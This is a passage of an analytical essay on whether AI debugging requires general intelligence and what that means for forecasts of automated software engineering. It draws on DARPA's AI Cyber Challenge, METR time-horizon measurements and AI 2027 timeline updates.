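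He also quotes a 1992 encyclopedia article in which the computer scientist Stuart Shapiro argued that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would also be a complete intelligent system. Shapiro thought that interpreting images correctly implied general intelligence too, at least on a broad view of interpretation. In each case, the task draws on many kinds of knowledge, and the conclusion is that whatever does it must be generally intelligent. Premise 3 is the same inference, made from three abilities.

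In vision, the step failed for a large and useful part of the problem when programs learned to classify ImageNet's photographs without being able to do much else. A defender of the "AI-complete" label can fairly reply that sorting photographs is a long way from seeing as well as a person. But many customers wanted photographs sorted, and programs could do that without matching the rest of human vision.

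Language is a better precedent for premise 3. Systems that handle language well can also write programs, summarise contracts and solve mathematical problems, so Shapiro was partly right that a good language system could do much else. Narrow tools could take over much of debugging early if it is like vision, but if it is like language, a system that debugs well will also be able to do much other work, though not necessarily most of what people can do.

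The way people apply the label is another reason to distrust it as a forecast. Yampolskiy describes a 2003 definition by Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who were working on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. They counted an AI problem as hard if no current program solved it and AI researchers agreed that a solution would be hard to find. A problem that is hard in this sense stops being hard once a program solves it. That is fine for a website, which can switch to a new puzzle, but researchers' agreement that a problem is hard isn't evidence of what kind of system will solve it.

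### Security flaws and specialised systems

The AI Cyber Challenge tested more specialised systems on unfamiliar bugs. DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, ran the two-year competition, which ended in August 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours searching real open-source projects for security flaws and trying to patch them without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in C and Java code. They wrote most of these by hand, drawing on past flaws, so that language models couldn't have memorised them.

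According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%. The teams also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted, and patched 11 of them. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists all 11 patches under Java and none under C. On average, the systems submitted a patch within 45 minutes, and each successful task cost about $152. The totals combine all seven teams, so they overstate what any one system could do.

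Most of the systems combined language models with fuzzers. A fuzzer runs a program on enormous numbers of altered inputs and checks for crashes. This requires no understanding of the program, but it works poorly when inputs must follow strict rules, as in a structured document. Nearly every random change makes such a document invalid, and the program rejects it before reaching the flawed code.

A language model can read the code that enforces the rules and write a short script that produces valid documents, which the fuzzer then varies. If a condition in the code still blocks the fuzzer, the model can construct an input that satisfies it. Most teams also used models to attack suspected flaws directly. Several systems passed failed attempts to the fuzzer, because a small change might make them work.

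Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the final in *SoK*. Their lead author is at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team. To see what the language models contributed, they ran a fuzzer alone on the same 63 flaws, with plenty of computing power and up to six hours per run. It found 34 of them, 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs tend to have more complicated rules. The teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java. Zhang and colleagues credit this largely to the language models.

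In a separate test of repair, Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, received an input that triggered each flaw and the resulting crash report. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, it produced a correct patch for 33 of the 63 flaws in at least one of three runs. A simple agent specialised for security patched 31 with the same model. Specialisation therefore made little difference to repair once someone had reproduced the failure.

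The second-place system, from the security company Trail of Bits, is the most relevant to premise 2 because it was close to a chain of narrow tools. The team broke the work into well-defined steps, used language models only where ordinary tools fell short, and avoided the most capable reasoning models. But the ranking is poor evidence about which design was best. The Trail of Bits system stopped working partway through the final, and so did the third-place system, which would have come second without its penalty for inaccurate submissions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliability and accuracy decided the order. They estimate that a system that simply applied basic techniques without breaking down would have finished in the top three.

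The competition is limited evidence against premise 3. The systems found and repaired flaws that were new to them, and few people would have called the models of 2025 generally intelligent. But finding and repairing security flaws usually requires little judgement about what a program is for. The organisers also supplied the code that feeds inputs into each project, which saved the systems some of the work of reproducing a failure. The language models were the least specialised part of these systems, and without them the teams would probably have missed most of the flaws in Java code. Fixing an important class of unfamiliar bugs seems to require some broad ability, but much less than a person has.

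### Whether coding ability comes with other abilities

Premise 3 would look more plausible if good debuggers were always good at everything else. One could test this by checking whether, across many models, those with higher debugging scores also do better at tasks such as legal reasoning or planning.

Nearly everything about language models has improved over time, which weakens this test. In Jiang and colleagues' distributed-system benchmark, the scores of all six OpenAI models follow the order of their release. Any other ability that OpenAI improved steadily over the same period would therefore correlate almost perfectly with debugging, even if the company had improved it by separate means. Comparing models of similar age and size would remove some of this effect.

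A still better test would be to give one copy of a model extra training in debugging, leave another copy alone, and test both on unrelated work such as legal reasoning. If the trained copy also became better at legal reasoning, the two skills would seem to share something. If only its debugging improved, that would favour the view that models had merely lacked practice. The training experiment that Gu and colleagues cite is weak evidence for this view, since practice at writing programs didn't even make models better at understanding them.

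A model's abilities can also vary widely within software engineering. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, was much better at building programs from published standards than at explaining OpenAI's delays. If a model can be that uneven within one field, it could presumably become an excellent debugger while remaining mediocre at work outside programming.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that debugging requires the other abilities. Children who are good at arithmetic tend to do well in other subjects too, but a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any of them and can't do anything else.

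### Three steps in a row

A simpler explanation for why AI systems struggled with debugging for so long is that a task requiring several steps in a row is difficult even if no step needs general intelligence. Suppose fixing a bug takes one successful step each of exploration, code analysis and reasoning. If a system has an independent 50% chance of succeeding at each step, it fixes the bug with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or one time in eight. In practice, engineers go back and forth between the three, so a hard bug might take ten steps or more.

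| Chance of success at each step | All of 3 steps | All of 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Steady improvement at each step of debugging can therefore look like a sudden gain in the ability to fix bugs. If a repair takes three steps and a system succeeds at each with probability 0.5, it fails on seven bugs out of eight. Someone who tests only complete repairs may conclude that it lacks some essential ability. When the probability reaches 0.95 per step, the system fixes about six bugs out of seven. It has only become more reliable at things it could already do, though it may seem to have gained the missing ability. With ten steps, most of the gain comes late. Raising the probability per step from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the share of bugs fixed only from 0.1% to 11%, but raising it further to 0.95 increases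 that share to 60%.

The calculation assumes that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. This is unlikely, because some bugs are harder than others in every respect. Suppose the system has a 90% chance of success at each step on half of the bugs and a 10% chance on the other half. Its average at each step is still 50%, but it fixes 73% of the easier bugs and 0.1% of the harder ones, or about 36% overall. That is nearly three times the 12.5% found by multiplying the averages. Multiplying average scores can therefore make debugging as a whole look much harder than it is.

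A system can also retry a step that failed. If it has a 50% chance of success at a step, always notices when it has failed, and gets a second independent attempt, its chance rises to 75%. With two attempts at each of three steps, it fixes 42% of bugs instead of 12.5%, and with three attempts it fixes 67%. This gain depends entirely on noticing the failure, so an agent that settles on its first plausible explanation, as many did in Jiang and colleagues' transcripts, does not benefit from extra attempts.

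Sometimes a system can skip a step. The models in Daxerer and colleagues' experiment found nearly all the faults in short programs just by reading them, so their ability to explore hardly mattered.

The chances of success at each step can be multiplied even if the steps aren't independent, as long as each chance takes the earlier steps into account. The probability of fixing a bug is the chance of finding the right evidence, times the chance of identifying the right cause given that evidence, times the chance of a correct repair given that cause. Researchers can estimate the later chances by giving the system the correct results of the earlier steps, as some benchmarks already do. If the product matches how often the system fixes the same bugs unaided, general intelligence isn't needed to explain its performance. If the system does much worse unaided, it must have trouble combining the steps,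 which would support premise 2 and make premise 3 more likely. Newman saw something like this in 2023, when GPT-4 came up with all three ideas for his document problem but never combined them.

A small repair test by Jiang and colleagues shows how such a comparison could work. On six bugs, an agent edited the right code in half of its attempts when given a correct diagnosis, and in none when given a wrong one. Without a diagnosis from the researchers, it succeeded in 2 of 18 attempts, or 11%. If the agent's own diagnoses of those bugs were right about 22% of the time, their accuracy would explain the whole result, since half of 22% is 11%. If they were right 60% of the time, we would expect it to succeed in about 30% of its attempts, and the shortfall would need another explanation. But chance alone could produce a gap of that size in only 18 attempts, so a convincing test would need many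 more bugs.

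## What debugging implies for when software engineering is automated

Until someone runs a test like that, forecasters must rely on evidence that AI systems fix many hard bugs and miss many others. They draw at least three conclusions from it about when AI will automate software engineering.

One prediction is that debugging will be the last bottleneck. AI systems would write nearly all new code, while engineers would keep their jobs and spend a growing share of their time on failures the systems can't explain. The article that Marcus quotes takes roughly this view. If it is right, output per engineer should level off however quickly AI writes code.

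Premise 4 implies that software engineering will be fully automated at about the same time as general intelligence arrives. A company would then let its last engineers go at about the time it could also do without most of its accountants, lawyers and managers.

Debugging may instead be automated early, in which case software companies could run without engineers while people still did most other office work. AI systems can practise on huge numbers of programs, and a computer can immediately check whether a fix passes the tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports faster progress on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose answers are harder to check.

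Dates alone may not distinguish between the last two views. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect automated coding first, then automated AI research, and then general intelligence, possibly within a year of automated coding. Automated engineering and general intelligence would then arrive close together, as premise 4 predicts, but because automated engineering helped to produce general intelligence rather than because it required it.

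### What a human debugger costs

Amdahl's law applies to an engineer's working week as well as to computer programs. Suppose debugging takes half of her 40 hours and AI can't help with it. Even if AI did everything else instantly, she would still need 20 hours, so her total speedup couldn't exceed 2×. If AI instead made her debugging four times faster and everything else ten times faster, the same work would take 20/4 + 20/10 = 7 hours, a speedup of 5.7×.

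Half is a high estimate of debugging's share. The table also shows the two ends of the range that Perscheid and colleagues report.

| Debugging's share | Debugging unchanged, rest instant | Debugging unchanged, rest 10× faster | Debugging 4× faster, rest 10× faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.0× | 3.6× | 7.7× |
| 40% | 2.5× | 2.2× | 6.3× |
| 50% | 2.0× | 1.8× | 5.7× |

In every row, a moderate improvement in debugging and a large one elsewhere beat a perfect solution to everything except debugging. A company that wants more software from the same engineers should therefore care a great deal about diagnostic tools, even if those tools are far from replacing anyone.

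Debugging also becomes a larger share of the work that remains. If debugging takes 20 of 40 hours and humans still do it while the rest becomes ten times faster, the total falls to 22 hours, 91% of which is debugging. Engineers might well report that debugging had taken over their jobs, even though the bugs had not become harder.

Bugs may become harder for people to fix when machines write the code. If the engineer's debugging time grows from 20 hours to 30 because she no longer knows the program, the whole job takes 32 hours and her speedup falls to 1.25×. But if an agent can replace a faulty component without anyone finding the fault, she avoids some of the original 20 hours of debugging.

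None of these speedups is full automation, because somebody still works the remaining hours. A company with a 5.7× speedup could keep all its engineers if it wanted 5.7 times as much software, or dismiss most of them if it wanted only as much as before.

### How METR measures time horizons

Forecasters who want a date usually start from METR's time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3, for example, had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

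METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page, describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the times for the rest. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

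*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *h* is 16 hours and *k* is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks and 29% of 40-hour tasks.

The hours in a model's time horizon measure how long a task takes a person who is new to the project. The model usually finishes much sooner. Someone who had worked on the project for years might also need far less time, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do an experienced employee's full day of work.

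METR groups its tasks mainly into software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and its tracker gives no separate horizon for debugging. But its example of a typical multi-hour task is "iteratively debugging a complex system", in which each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what she has already tried. METR also has tasks close to the narrow version of the claim. One of them, speeding up a Python program by using a graphics processor, takes a specialist about eight hours, according to emptysqua.re's review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. This is an optimisation task, though, and doesn't require explaining an unexpected slowdown.

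The time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. A model with a long horizon could therefore reliably fail at some kinds of diagnosis.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) says that agents often have more trouble stringing actions together than with any single step. This fits the earlier calculation about consecutive steps and suggests that time horizons could grow quickly as models become more reliable.

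### Clean tasks and messy ones

Unlike most of a programmer's work, METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. A complaint such as the library reader's is messy because it comes without a failing test, and someone may have to ask the librarians what the rule is.

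*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, roughly estimates that AI time horizons are two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. On tasks whose results are cheap and easy to check, it estimates that they are about 20 times longer than on METR's, though Redwood had expected them to be only four times longer. A model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then have a horizon of five to eight hours on ordinary company work and about 320 hours, or eight working weeks, on easily checked work.

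Debugging can fall at either end of that range. An agent porting a program can compare its version with the old one thousands of times an hour, but an agent investigating a slowdown it can't reproduce may have to wait a week to find out whether it was right.

If messy work always cuts horizons to a third, it delays automation by 1.6 doublings, or about six months if horizons double every four months. Redwood sees no sign that the gap is growing rapidly. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it is. He uses figures on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI, and reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If the gap kept growing, the delay would grow too.

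Naam is right that evidence from real work should count for more than a benchmark, but four months is a short period. Employees may also give harder tasks to better models, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the improvement. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had published less.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new evaluations in November. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful. Like debugging,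 designing an evaluation involves deciding what is worth measuring, which Newman's team also found hard at Scalyr.

### Newman's estimate and an update

In late 2025, Newman used METR's trend to estimate when AI would automate software engineering. He argued in Second Thoughts that AI systems would first have to handle projects of about 100 person-years, the size of Scalyr. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 200,000 hours. The best models then had a horizon of about two hours, so it would have to grow 100,000-fold. That takes between 16 and 17 doublings, which Newman rounded to 16. At seven months per doubling, this growth would take 112 months, until around the beginning of 2035.

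He added a few years for models to get from 50% success to full competence, which moved the date to the late 2030s. With a doubling time of four months, for which the METR data gave some evidence, he got the early 2030s. He warned against taking any of these dates too seriously because they were all based on one graph.

By May 2026, METR had measured a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so three of Newman's doublings had taken well under a year. From 16 hours, 13.6 doublings remain. The table repeats his calculation from that point and shows what happens if smaller projects are enough. Its shortest doubling time, 89 days, is METR's estimate for the period since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 131 days for the period since 2023.

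| Project the AI must handle | Doublings left | 7 months each | 4 months each | 89 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person-year | 7.0 | mid-2030 | autumn 2028 | early 2028 |
| 10 person-years | 10.3 | spring 2032 | autumn 2029 | late 2028 |
| 100 person-years | 13.6 | spring 2034 | late 2030 | autumn 2029 |

These dates are for 50% success on tasks like METR's, so Newman's extra years for full competence and real working conditions would be added to them.

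The starting point is also uncertain. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May, because few of those tasks were that long. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the true starting point is 66 hours instead of 16, the dates that assume a four-month doubling time come about eight months earlier.

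The doubling time is also uncertain because difficulty may not rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in length adds the same amount of difficulty. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted partly to the years when models were making that easier advance may overstate how fast they will improve on longer tasks.

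*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, gives a different reason to expect a slowdown. It puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and attributes the increase to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets. Once it is a large part, probably in 2026 or 2027, that spending can grow only as fast as the budgets.

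### Whether each doubling gets easier

Lifland instead expects doublings to take less and less time. An AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have no length at which it failed half the time, so its horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such systems are possible, growth must speed up at some point. He also thinks going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five, because planning and noticing mistakes help with both of the long tasks.

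Small changes in the doubling time have large effects. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, considered doublings that each took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the next takes 3.6, and even infinitely many take only 4 / 0.1 = 40 months in total. Starting from 16 hours in May 2026, the horizon would reach 100 person-years in late 2028. If each doubling took 10% more time instead, it would get there in early 2035. It is hard to distinguish between these trends with a few years of noisy data.

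Newman thinks long projects need skills that short ones don't. At Scalyr, for example, he learned to look through a month of operational problems and find one change that would prevent a category of them. He hadn't needed to do this on Writely, which took about one person-year, and he thinks more projects of that size wouldn't have taught him how.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, takes a position between these in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. Her example of a task that people can't divide up is debugging one failing test, which takes about an hour. Having one person write a print statement and another read the error message would be hopeless, because each step depends on everything before it. But a project that takes many months is mostly a collection of shorter tasks that a team can share. If this is true of nearly all long projects,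 AI systems that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size.

She doubts it will work completely, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. Hard bugs are another likely exception. Several people can test different explanations of a failure at once, but when each result determines what to look at next, extra workers don't help much. The investigation of Newman's slow search index proceeded this way, although much of the time was spent waiting for releases.

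### AI 2027's list of gaps

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to list the gaps that would remain between a model with excellent benchmark scores and a "superhuman coder", a system that does all the coding of an AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. Their *Timelines Forecast*, the supplement on coding forecasts to *AI 2027*, starts from the point when models have mastered RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and estimates how many months of progress at the 2024 pace it would take to close each gap. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates. The table gives the medians.

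| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people a long time | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No tests supplied, only a vague goal | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Debugging isn't on the list of gaps, but two gaps that are on it often apply to hard bugs, because the engineer has a large codebase and no failing test. Lifland estimated that closing those two gaps would take nine months in total, Jurkovic estimated six, and FutureSearch estimated 29. Much of the disagreement about when coding would be automated was therefore about conditions that also make debugging hard.

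Lifland and Jurkovic estimated the gap for missing tests from how much worse models did on RE-Bench when they couldn't make several attempts and keep the best. That is a weak proxy for debugging from a vague complaint, where the engineer must first work out what counts as success. Lifland's 80% range for this gap runs from 0.8 to 45 months, which shows how little evidence he had.

Taking everything into account, the medians for a superhuman coder in April 2025 were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch.

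### Forecasts that moved closer

The OpenAI forecaster Newman answered in 2023 was Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had just debated AI timelines with Cotra and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch. Kokotajlo's median estimate of the time until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs was four years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

Kokotajlo and Erdil also looked for an earlier event they disagreed about, and chose one that involved debugging. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who doesn't write code, but he had many ideas for machine-learning experiments. He thought that within four years AI assistants could probably write and debug the code for most of them, in place of human engineers. Erdil thought they probably couldn't within 15. With one of the four years left, agents can already build large programs from clear descriptions, so Kokotajlo looks much closer to being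 right. He could still be wrong if the experiments often fail in ways the agents can't explain.

About a year after the debate, Cotra noted that models had improved almost twice as fast as she had expected on tasks that took a few hours. She had also expected useful personal assistants by then, but they hadn't appeared.

Cotra underestimated progress again in 2026. In January, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Cotra wrote that her forecast now felt much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December if it could still be measured. She gave a 10% chance that AI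 research would be fully automated by then.

The AI Futures Project also changed its forecasts, which now predict when an "automated coder" will arrive. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. One reason was that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs, at 80% success, from three years to one. This alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time of four months.

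An automated coder may fall short of full automation, because the milestone only requires that the company would rather give up its engineers than its AI. The company could make that choice while a few engineers were still useful for the worst bugs, since the AI's speed at everything else might outweigh losing their help. The bottleneck view could therefore remain true for a while after this milestone.

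By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) had become less confident in using time horizons to predict when software engineering will be automated. They said it was unclear what horizon an automated coder needed, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. That speedup should reflect time lost to debugging if the companies measure it well.

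A much larger change followed in November, after METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher", which would let a company do without human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Since they expect automated coding to come before automated research, this forecast also implies an automated coder by 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar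 work before 2028.

That is a lot to conclude from one report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR's measure of progress relies on tasks that are easy to check. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi, a blogger who follows AI closely and shares much of the group's concern, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

METR's report also shows how much individual and overall speedups can differ. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, but even if they were accurate for some tasks, a bottleneck elsewhere could explain the smaller overall speedup. If AI made 45% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the overall speedup would be 1.7×. The unchanged work could include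 debugging, waiting for computing power, or deciding which experiments to run, so the figures don't show which of these is the bottleneck.

### OpenAI's target of March 2028

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has described as a system able to complete larger research projects on its own. It would have to debug its own experiments, which GPT-6 Astra can often do, and also notice when a plausible result is wrong.

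Newman wrote in 2025 that the target was inconsistent with the trend and would take a major breakthrough. At seven months per doubling, a two-hour horizon would grow to only about 32 hours by March 2028. Newer measurements weaken his objection. Starting from 16 hours in May 2026, four-month doublings give a horizon of about 720 hours in March 2028, or a little over four working months. Seven-month doublings give about 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks.

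A language-model researcher who commented on the essay in Second Thoughts said the average project in the field takes three to four months. On the faster trend, AI would be able to complete a project of that length roughly by OpenAI's target date, with a 50% success rate on clean tasks. If messy work cuts the time horizon to a third, it would be only about six weeks by then. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards the target.

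### A week of messy work

In 2025, a forum commenter who doubted short timelines said that competent independent work by AI would change his mind. Another commenter asked whether it would count if AI often completed messy software tasks that take a skilled person a week. The AI would have to resolve ambiguities with whoever set the task and do a good deal of debugging. The sceptic agreed, and said that even a time horizon of 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would be enough.

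AI systems have cleared the easier bar on METR's tasks and far exceeded it on work that is easy to check. It is less clear whether they have cleared it on realistic tasks. Redwood's discount reduces the 16-hour horizon of May 2026 to five to eight hours, just short of the bar. If horizons kept doubling every four months, they would have reached 15 to 23 hours on ordinary company work by November. Under the simplified curve with *k* = 1, a model with that horizon would still complete only about 27% to 36% of week-long tasks. Naam's figures suggest that the true rate is lower.

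There is also some direct evidence. For example, humans intervened in more than half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The test would allow some of these interventions, since an agent may ask what the task means, but it would not allow a human to correct a wrong diagnosis. METR learned that research at Anthropic in October still advanced mainly with AI's help rather than through AI's fully independent contributions, although METR saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more.

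This is slower than some people at the companies had expected. Anthropic predicted in early 2025 that AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields would emerge by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* concluded that, for this to happen, AI systems would have to usually succeed by June 2026 at engineering tasks that take a company's employees two weeks, and by September at randomly chosen tasks that take many months. Redwood gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

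On the public evidence, agents have therefore not yet passed the week-long test, though they may within a year if the faster trends hold. AI companies could settle this by picking week-long tasks at random from their engineers' queues, before anyone knows how hard the tasks are, and giving them to agents. They would record separately when a person answered a question and when a person had to find the bug.
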